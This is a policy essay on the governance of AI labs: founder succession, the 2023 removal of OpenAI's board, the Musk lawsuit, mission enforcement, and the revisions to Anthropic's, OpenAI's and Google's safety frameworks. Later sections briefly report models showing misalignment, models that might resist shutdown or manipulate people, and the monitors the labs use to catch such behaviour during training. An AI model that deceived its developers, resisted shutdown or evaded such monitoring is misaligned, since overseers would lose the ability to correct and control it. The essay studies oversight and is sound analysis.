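OpenAI has published no comparable rules for replacing its founders. Its Foundation appoints the company's directors, who appoint the chief executive, and this arrangement stays the same when Altman or Brockman leaves. This is succession by office in Weber's sense. Its advantage is that it needs no special share, but the directors have no published standard for judging whether a candidate will keep to the mission.

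OpenAI is the only one of the three labs whose board has tried to replace a founder against his will. It dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, and he returned four days later after a staff revolt and pressure from investors (Stokel-Walker, *As Anthropic Goes Public*, 2026). In those four days the board named two interim chief executives, first Mira Murati and then Emmett Shear. Murati joined the calls for Altman's return, and most of the staff threatened to leave. The directors had the legal right to choose a leader but had not prepared a successor whom employees would follow. This fits Weber's view that a leader chosen by the inner circle still needs the community's acceptance.

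In a 2025 interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, Altman suggested that he would be ashamed if OpenAI were not the first large company with an AI chief executive. He was not announcing a plan, and such a plan would be hard to reconcile with the statement he and Brockman issued in November 2026 that people must remain in control of the future.

Google DeepMind has not published rules for replacing Hassabis. It is a division without its own board, so Sundar Pichai and, above him, Alphabet's directors would choose his successor. They could pick another scientist who shares Hassabis's concerns or an executive known for launching products.

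Pichai replaced Larry Page as Alphabet's chief executive in 2019. Page and Brin gave up their jobs but kept enough votes between them to outvote everyone else. Anthropic's rule appears stricter, since a founder who quits can lose a place in the LLC. This prevents absent founders from controlling the company for decades, but a founder who resigns in protest may lose influence when it would be most useful.

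### Does founder control protect the mission or postpone the test?

Anthropic's founders wanted extra votes partly to protect themselves from outside shareholders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its structure may lead to decisions against their financial interests, even in the long term. It also says there that it chose not to develop image and video models so that it could use its computing power for research and safety. That choice is some evidence of restraint, although a company short of computing power might have made it for commercial reasons.

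The weak record of other safeguards strengthens the case for founder control. Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School studied mission guardians, which are bodies inside a for-profit company that can override its investors. According to Fortune, only three companies have ever had them: Ben & Jerry's, OpenAI and Anthropic. The guardians lost at Ben & Jerry's, and OpenAI's had to reinstate Altman after firing him. Anthropic's trustees may well need allies with votes, and founders who helped create the Trust are more likely to support them than investment funds are.

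Founder control has not generally been bad for investors either. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter on technology companies that have gone public in the United States since 1980. Those with more than one class of share beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. The gap may exist because strong companies can more easily get investors to accept weak voting rights. The figures also cover only three years, and worries about entrenched founders mostly concern later years.

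*The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), by Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel, argues that a founder may be the best leader when a company goes public and a poor one 20 years later, but extra votes keep the founder in charge either way. It proposes that such votes should expire after a fixed period unless the other shareholders agree to extend them.

A fixed date for ending the founders' voting control would be risky for a safety lab, because investors could wait for it and then vote for faster releases. Under Anthropic's rule, though, as long as the founders can win every general vote, nobody will learn whether the Trust can protect the mission without them. The trustees might first have to oppose a determined majority of shareholders after 20 years, when the people who best understood the arrangement have left.

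Founder control is probably worth having while Anthropic is growing this fast and its Trust is so new. But it will do little lasting good unless the founders use the time to prepare their replacements. They could follow the example of AA, where Wilson gave up authority while he was still alive and available for advice, and the conference learned to disagree with him.

Anthropic could appoint a chief executive from outside the founding group while at least four founders still vote the Class F share. The founders would agree to leave decisions about model releases to the new chief executive and the board, and to use their votes only to block a takeover or a change of purpose. If the new chief executive then delayed a profitable model because of a bad test result, without any founder asking for it, Anthropic would have its first real evidence that the mission no longer depended on its founders.

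## Whether anyone can enforce a mission

Good rules for choosing a successor are of little use if nobody can remove a chief executive. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days, although its legal right to dismiss him was never in serious doubt. Courts and state officials can also enforce a mission, but they act much more slowly than AI labs.

### Five days in November 2023

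At that time a nonprofit governed all of OpenAI, including the capped-profit company that sold ChatGPT, so investors could not vote the directors out. The board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked at OpenAI. The other three held no shares in it: Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University.

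On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three independent directors removed Altman. The board announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples (OpenAI, 2023). The directors made Mira Murati, chief technology officer, interim chief executive. They also removed Brockman as board chair, and he then quit. Satya Nadella, chief executive of Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had no warning, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

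By Saturday, Microsoft's lawyers were drawing up papers for a new company to take in OpenAI's staff, according to court documents (Luciano-Adams, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*, 2026). Microsoft would also buy the OpenAI shares of anyone who joined. One of OpenAI's founders put the cost at about $25 billion (Gulf News, *Microsoft boss 'proud' of profit-making OpenAI investment*, 2026), and Microsoft's CEO, Satya Nadella, acknowledged offering up to $29 billion (Atkins, *Microsoft CEO Defends Role In OpenAI's Rehiring Of Altman*, 2026). Meanwhile, Sutskever confirmed in testimony, OpenAI's remaining directors were talking to Anthropic about a merger that would have put Anthropic's leaders in charge of both companies (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026).

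On Sunday night the directors turned Altman down again and replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Shear soon threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence against Altman, according to *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They would stay only if every director resigned, new independent directors joined the board, and Altman and Brockman returned. Sutskever signed too. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), which described a copy of the letter, the staff also alleged that the board had told executives that letting OpenAI be destroyed would be consistent with the mission. Some investors were considering lawsuits, and rivals were approaching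 OpenAI's researchers.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-head of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and the economist Larry Summers also joined. Microsoft gained a non-voting observer on the board. The following week, Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI published that the company had not lost a single employee or customer. But the old directors had kept Altman and Brockman off the new board at first and got the company to commission an outside review.

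### Why the directors acted

The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review, interviewing dozens of people and examining more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the board dismissed Altman because trust between them had broken down, not because of worries about safety, security, the speed of OpenAI's work or its finances. The firm also concluded that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct did not require them to remove him.

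Taylor and Summers oversaw the review. Both had joined the board in the deal that restored Altman, and OpenAI never published the full report, as OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) notes. Outsiders therefore learned more from the spring 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, where several of the people involved testified.

Sutskever said he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the board's request, he had compiled a 52-page document of evidence for what he called a "consistent pattern of lying". Toner cited a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight, rather than a single cause, according to CBS News' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman takes stand in court bout with Elon Musk* (2026). Murati complained of Altman "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as quoted in Khaleej Times'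 *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied being dishonest. Nadella found the board's explanation unconvincing and suspected jealousy or poor communication.

These witnesses largely agree with WilmerHale that the dispute was about trust. But trust in the chief executive affects safety, because directors who meet a few times a year depend on managers to tell them what a model can do. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure could work only if its leaders kept the board informed, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). She also said the stakes for AI safety were about to get much higher.

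Musk's lawyer contended that Altman had released the model GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert for Musk's side, was asked to assume this was true. He said that no board should accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe. The court never decided whether the allegation was true.

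The directors' main complaint was that they could not rely on Altman's word, and their doubts about safety followed from that. Nobody has shown that they dismissed him to stop a particular dangerous model. The directors never made a public case on safety grounds, so employees who cared about safety had little reason to side with them.

### The staff, the computers and the money could leave

The board controlled the nonprofit, the company's name and the right to appoint its managers, but it could not make anyone work for those managers. The directors therefore had much less power, in Weber's sense, than their legal documents gave them.

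Employees had a financial reason to want the crisis over. Investors led by Thrive Capital were about to buy shares from employees and others at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the purchase in doubt (Clark, Holmes and Victor, *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*). After he returned, it was set to go ahead, and the investors expected to buy up to $1 billion of stock, possibly more (Heeter and Clark, *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns*). If all of the $1 billion had gone to the 770 employees, they would have received an average of about $1.3 million each.

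For a researcher with $3 million of OpenAI shares that weekend, supporting the board was the only choice likely to cost her money. If she stayed under Shear while her colleagues left, the investors might withdraw and her shares could lose most of their value. If she followed Altman to Microsoft, it would buy her shares. If Altman came back, she could sell some of them within weeks.

Employees may still have signed for reasons other than money. Many admired Altman, and they wrote that the directors had undermined the mission. Sutskever, who had more reason than most to oppose Altman's return, said he signed to save the company from destruction.

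OpenAI also depended on Microsoft for computing power. According to GeekWire, Nadella testified that Microsoft had diverted scarce computing resources from its own AI teams to OpenAI, and that he wanted access to the technology the partnership produced. In 2023 he said, "We have the people, we have the compute, we have the data". Microsoft could therefore have continued much of the work if OpenAI had collapsed.

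Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus for us" about how best to pursue the nonprofit's mission, and made the staff's threat to leave more credible. If the directors had held out, most of OpenAI's researchers could have built the same kind of models at Microsoft, which no nonprofit controls, so a director who cared only about the mission could reasonably have given in.

The Novo Nordisk Foundation was in a much stronger position when it replaced the drug company's directors in 2025 than OpenAI's board was when it fired Sam Altman in 2023. A drug company keeps its factories and patents even if its managers quit in protest, but OpenAI's most valuable asset was a few hundred people whom rivals would have hired.

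The directors also weakened their own position. WilmerHale found that they had acted without notifying important partners, conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond. They might have kept more support if they had published some of Sutskever's evidence on the Friday and secured Microsoft's neutrality beforehand. But it is doubtful that Microsoft would have agreed or kept the plan from Altman.

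Their defeat also affected who oversaw OpenAI afterwards. Luciano-Adams reports that Nadella vetoed some proposed directors and approved others, although Taylor testified that the outgoing board had formally appointed its successors. Nadella said he had mostly suggested general business leaders because he "didn't think the challenge was safety". Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, told the court that the new directors lacked the safety experience of the old ones. Altman later said of the board's legal power to fire him that "in practice it didn't quite work", and called this a governance failure, according to California Insider's *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*.

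Anthropic's trustees could face the same problem, and they may have less power to replace directors than their four board seats suggest. Ortutay reports that they elect three directors on their own. They nominate a fourth, but need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person. She expects the founders to control the committee. If they do, the trustees cannot replace a majority of the board against the founders' wishes. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule requiring Anthropic's managers to defer to the board on whether to release a model.

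### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had broken a charitable trust, a legal duty to use donated property for the purpose the donor gave it for, by turning OpenAI into a commercial business. He also claimed that they had unjustly enriched themselves, and accused Microsoft of helping them. He wanted up to $150 billion paid to OpenAI's nonprofit, Altman and Brockman removed, and the for-profit company dismantled.

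A jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours after three weeks of evidence. The law gave Musk three years to sue, and the jurors evidently believed he had known about the conduct he complained of for longer than that. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted their advisory verdict on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, so no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its mission.

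A deadline like this is a particular problem when a mission drifts gradually. When OpenAI created its capped-profit company in 2019, the nonprofit's board was still in control, so a donor who sued then would have struggled to show any harm. By 2024 the change was much easier to see, but the jury decided that Musk had waited too long. OpenAI's largest reorganisation, in October 2025, came after he sued, so the judge restricted what the lawyers could ask about it.

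Musk might well have lost even if he had sued in time. OpenAI's lawyers argued that his donations came with no conditions, which would mean there was no charitable trust to enforce. They also said he had supported creating a for-profit company and was now trying to damage a competitor of his own AI business. Most legal analysts considered his case weak, according to an analysis quoted in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026).

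Schizer gave the strongest evidence that the nonprofit had accepted a bad deal. Under the 2023 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would need to make $275 billion to pay its investors their promised returns. Microsoft's share was $92 billion and the nonprofit's was $6.08 billion, or about 2.2%. Schizer doubted that the nonprofit had properly valued what it gave up. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake had since grown to around $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer answered that the nonprofit could have had more. They were arguing about how much money the nonprofit received, which a court can measure more easily than whether OpenAI develops AI safely.

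Musk said after the verdict that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*). Gonzalez Rogers suggested that this would be difficult, because when Musk learned of the changes is a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's answer. Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*, expect an appeal court to consider only the narrow question of timing. They see the case as a sign of how hard it is to rely on private individuals to hold a nonprofit to its purpose.

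### What state attorneys general can do

American law mostly leaves enforcing a charity's mission to state attorneys general, because the charity's beneficiaries are often too numerous or too vaguely defined to sue. An attorney general can demand a charity's records and ask a court to block a transaction, recover misused assets or remove directors. OpenAI's nonprofit is incorporated in Delaware and has its headquarters in California, so it answers to the attorneys general of both states.

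They have already achieved more than Musk did. Before OpenAI reorganised in 2025, they negotiated for nearly a year and obtained terms that keep the Foundation in control and let its safety committee halt a release. Those terms have had some effect. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of Anthropic's original trustees, as a director. Stokel-Walker reports that he attends the company's board meetings without a vote. The Foundation now has two directors who do not vote on the company's board, as Delaware had required. The other is Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee.

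The officials had strong leverage over OpenAI's reorganisation because OpenAI needed them not to oppose it. They have much less over routine decisions. If OpenAI rushed a model's testing and planned to release the model within a week, an attorney general would first have to hear about it, probably from an employee. The state's lawyers would then need experts to explain the test and a judge willing to accept that a product launch threatened a charity's purpose. Pennsylvania's attorney general stopped the sale of Hershey in about two months, but the trustees had announced that sale publicly and could not have completed it in a week.

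Most attorneys general are elected, so they may be reluctant to harm a large local employer or too eager to be seen fighting one. The public also cannot easily judge how well they supervise OpenAI. Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that such organisations do not have to disclose much.

State officials' authority over charitable assets does not extend to every lab. Anthropic has been a for-profit company from the start, and Google DeepMind belongs to one, so neither has a founding charity whose assets state officials could protect. They can still enforce consumer protection and other general laws against both companies.

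### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Shareholders of Anthropic and OpenAI Group PBC can sue directors who fail to balance profit with the company's public benefit. Delaware's General Corporation Law limits this right to shareholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

The stake a shareholder needs in order to sue therefore differs greatly between the two companies. At the offer price of $83, about 24,100 Anthropic shares would be enough. OpenAI was unlisted and valued at $852 billion at the time of the Musk trial, so a shareholder needed a stake of roughly $17 billion. Sutskever's stake, worth about $7 billion, would not have been enough on its own. Brockman's was worth about $30 billion, so he could have sued, but as OpenAI's president he was unlikely to. The people the public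 benefit is meant to help cannot sue at all, because directors owe them no duty under Delaware law.

A shareholder who qualifies must still overcome the law's deference to directors. A decision stands if the directors who made it were informed and had no conflict of interest, and if some person of sound judgment would approve it. Owning shares in the company is not by itself a conflict.

Suppose Anthropic's safety team reports that a new model helped testers plan a cyberattack in 3 of 200 attempts. The directors read the report, question the team for two hours and vote to release the model with an extra filter, because a competitor is about to launch a similar model. A shareholder might think the decision reckless and sue, but a judge would almost certainly uphold it. The shareholder would have a better case if the directors had never asked for the report.

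Suits over the balancing duty have been very rare since Delaware created public benefit corporations in 2013, so there is little case law on what counts as a failure to balance. Few of these companies have listed shares, and Ortutay notes that the others, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker, are much smaller than Anthropic. Shareholders also have little incentive to sue over this duty, since they would be spending their own money to make the company earn less.

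Charities are the most likely exceptions. If Anthropic's founders give away most of their shares as they have pledged, some charities will easily pass the $2 million threshold, and a few may care more about AI safety than about the share price. They would still have to persuade a judge under the same lenient standard.

Investors may find it easier to sue over false statements than over bad decisions. Under federal securities law, a listed company can be liable for misleading shareholders about something important to them, and they can sue however few shares they own. If Anthropic told investors that it had completed a safety test when it had not, they could sue once the truth came out and the share price fell. That risk gives the company a reason to describe its safety work accurately, but also to promise less. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told Ortutay that the disclosure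 expected of a public company could be as powerful as the other mechanisms in Anthropic's structure.

### How quickly each enforcer could act

A lab may launch a model only days after the final safety tests. The table compares what each enforcer could do in that time. The times for emergency action are estimates.

| Enforcer | What it can see | What it can do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation and its safety committee | The safety information that OpenAI's directors receive | Halt a release or replace the directors | Days |
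| Anthropic's trustees | Notice of certain major actions, and what directors tell them | Replace at least three directors | Days or weeks |
| State attorneys general (OpenAI only, as a charity) | Records they demand from the nonprofit | Ask a court to block a decision or remove directors | Weeks in an emergency; nearly a year for the 2025 terms |
| A donor such as Musk | Documents and testimony obtained in a lawsuit | Ask a court for money or a change of structure | About two years from filing to verdict |
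| Shareholders of a public benefit corporation | Company reports and some internal records | Ask a court to overturn a decision | Months or years |

A court order could still do some good after a model is released, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their main models on servers they control or rent, and a judge could make them withdraw it. But by then users might have done serious harm with the model, and competitors would probably have launched something similar. Courts are better suited to slow, visible changes, such as a merger or the removal of a safety committee's powers.

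Only the bodies inside the labs could realistically stop a release before it happens, but they are also the most exposed to the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. The attorneys general could back them up. If OpenAI's managers ignored the safety committee's order to halt a release, the committee's chair could be required to tell both states within a day, and state lawyers could ask a judge for an emergency order that week. The judge would only have to decide whether the committee had the right to stop the release, not whether the model was dangerous.

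## Safety policies that the labs write and revise themselves

An order to halt a release needs a rule to support it, and the AI labs' most detailed rules are in their safety frameworks, the written policies that link dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. Each lab writes its own framework, judges whether its models have crossed the thresholds in it, and can change the text. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all revised theirs, sometimes tightening the requirements and sometimes loosening them.

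### What a safety framework promises

The basic promise is that if a model becomes capable of something dangerous, the lab will have certain protections in place before going further. For example, if a lab found that a model could give a biology graduate serious help with making a weapon, the lab would have to block such requests reliably and make the model hard to steal before releasing it.

Managers usually decide whether the lab has met its own conditions. Under the February version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, approve each risk assessment before sending it to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. They also propose changes to the policy. The board approves these changes after consulting the trustees, who have no veto. At OpenAI, an internal advisory group makes recommendations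 and management decides, though the Safety and Security Committee can overrule management. Google DeepMind relies on internal councils.

Some governments now require large developers to publish a safety framework. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, note that California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation is unclear. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $1 million every eight minutes.

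Anthropic and OpenAI also keep the documents they write to comply with the law separate from their main safety policies. Anthropic addresses California's requirements in a compliance framework. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May for the same purpose and said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. A lab may therefore be able to weaken its more ambitious voluntary policy without changing the document that regulators enforce.

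### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of protections for models of a certain capability. ASL-2 covered the models of the time, ASL-3 covered more dangerous ones, and the higher levels were largely undefined. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case.

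The table lists the main changes since then.

| Version | Date | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; doubles the interval between some tests to six months |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Splits the AI research threshold into two levels |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders whom ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Drops the promise to pause whatever rivals do; adds regular risk reports and public safety goals |
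| 3.1 | April 2026 | Clarifies the AI research threshold; states that Anthropic remains free to pause |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | Lets the trustees request outside reviews and approve the choice of reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons |

In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) disclosed several lapses in its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also lengthened the testing interval, saying the shorter one had rushed its teams and lowered the quality of their work. This explanation is plausible, but the company relaxed the testing deadline shortly after missing it.

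The policy did affect what Anthropic built. To meet the ASL-3 standard, the company developed classifiers, which are programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material about weapons. Anthropic activated the standard for Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, although it was not certain that the model had crossed the threshold.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had narrowed the ASL-3 security requirement in what it called a minor revision. The old standard did not require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. The new one also excluded sophisticated insiders in general and anyone a state had compromised. The old standard would have covered a skilled engineer who copied a model to sell it, but the new one probably would not.

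### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic removed its unilateral promise to pause. Its main argument was that the risk to the public depends on every developer. If a careful lab stopped while others continued, the company argued, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research at the frontier.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) added three practical reasons. First, its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold. Biology was the clearest case, because models passed the quick tests, and more powerful models were available by the time a slower laboratory trial finished. Second, American politics had turned against regulation. Third, some of the protections it had planned for later levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organisation RAND had described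 security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic said it could have defined the later levels to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated their purpose.

The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. It also contains two promises to delay development or deployment, both of which depend on competitors:

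- If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every such rival can make that case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals have models of similar strength, and one rival has weak safeguards. The first promise would not apply because Anthropic isn't clearly ahead, nor would the second, because of that rival's weak safeguards. Anthropic could continue, since the policy would require it to delay only in the two situations where delaying would set it back least. As with the OpenAI Charter's promise to step aside, the company that would lose ground also judges whether the conditions have been met.

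Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments were worth much. An Anthropic insider replied in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The insider conceded that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic had bound itself. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes one executive, who told TIME that making unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

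Anthropic may be right that a pause by one lab would do little good. But competition was already intense in 2023, and the promise was valuable largely because it applied even when rivals did not cooperate. Staff, customers and lawmakers could rely on it without predicting what OpenAI would do. They now have to trust Anthropic's judgment of its competitors as well as of its own models.

The rewrite also gave the trustees one veto. If Anthropic decides to proceed largely because other companies' models already create similar risks, both the board and the Trust must explicitly approve the risk report. An extra check is sensible here because this is the argument that commercial pressure makes most tempting. However, the veto exists only in the policy, which the board can change without the trustees' approval as long as it consults them.

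Anthropic has kept some of its new promises. It aimed to build an automated system by January 2027 that was at least as good at defeating its safeguards as the combined participants in its public bug-bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. The regular risk reports have also revealed failures. In August, Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The policy had required strong protections throughout that period, so someone needs to check that such commitments are working, even when they are sincere.

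### Anthropic meets its threshold for faster AI research

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told investors that it had met the policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

Anthropic meets the threshold if it has a model that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling of the pace at which its models improve. For the second condition, AI must plausibly be responsible for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to produce further acceleration. Suppose models used to gain 10 points a year on some measure and now gain 20. If extra computers explained eight of the ten additional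 points, Anthropic would probably not have met the threshold.

METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, had questioned Anthropic's assessments twice. In February Anthropic argued that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. In August Anthropic estimated that progress had accelerated by less than a factor of two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. According to Zinner, METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version of the report. Even so, most relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards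 thinking that Anthropic had not crossed the threshold by then.

METR also made its own estimate from internal data and staff interviews over about 11 weeks. It estimated that the acceleration was roughly a factor of two, with a range of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, concluded from its public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

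Outsiders cannot fully check any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included forecasts for future models, the kind of evidence on which Anthropic based its November decision. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that earlier review, but removed nothing from it. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR takes no payment for this work, but the labs supply the access and computing credits it needs.

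Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to more monitoring, security research, alignment testing and outside review. For example, it plans to log all critical AI development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. These are substantial tasks, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to stop while it completes them. Before February, Anthropic had committed not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. That commitment no longer applied in November, though Anthropic might have met it anyway.

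### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023. It rated each model low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. With safeguards in place, every rating had to be medium or below for OpenAI to release a model, and high or below for it to continue developing one.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework kept two capability levels, High and Critical, and no longer included persuasion among the risks it tracked. Models that reached High needed sufficient safeguards before release, and those that reached Critical needed them during development too. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the overall risk had changed, to announce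 the adjustment, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

These conditions are stricter than headlines about the change suggested, but the condition about overall risk has a weakness. Suppose models with poor safeguards already give dangerous help 1,000 times a month, and weaker safeguards at OpenAI would add 50 cases. OpenAI could reasonably call a 5% increase small. If ten developers reasoned the same way, together they would add 500 cases, a 50% increase. Anthropic's policy on marginal risk has the same problem, so it matters who has to approve such an argument.

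OpenAI became more cautious about cyberattacks as its models improved. By December 2025 it was planning as though each new model could reach the High level (Coulton, 2025, *OpenAI*). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework in August 2026, when most of it dated from 2023. Altman said that month that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", meaning they sometimes pursued aims their developers did not intend.

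The first framework focused on what outsiders might do with a released model. By 2026 OpenAI also had to control what its models did during training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every fragment of text it produces. Automated systems then investigate anything suspicious, including the model's actions and any available reasoning, and OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes.

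Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the August rules gave staff another 30 minutes to show that an alert was a false alarm. If they could not, they had to pause the training run or test immediately. A model could therefore keep running for about an hour after the first sign of trouble. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system could now stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

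OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. It now requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the people who want to proceed, so an inconclusive test is not enough to show that the model is safe. The method works only if reviewers are willing to reject a weak case, and OpenAI still appoints most of the people involved.

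### Google's framework and its weapons pledge

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and revised it twice in 2025. The framework sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. In the February 2025 version, Google warned that its adoption of some safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. That September it added levels for models that could manipulate people on a large scale, and addressed models that might resist attempts to shut them down.

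Google made a more visible change to its AI Principles, which it had written in 2018 after employees protested against its work on software for analysing military drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, such as weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. In February 2025 Google removed the list and promised instead to use human oversight, follow international law and respect human rights. Hassabis, who had asked for an ethics board when he sold DeepMind to Google, explained the change with James Manyika, another Google executive. They wrote that democracies should lead in AI at a time of global competition.

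Google's old pledge let outsiders identify a violation by looking at a product's purpose. The new wording leaves much more to Google's judgment, even if there is a reasonable argument that a company can help a democracy defend itself. Google gave up the specific limit as military work was becoming more attractive to its competitors.

### Two audits of the labs' promises

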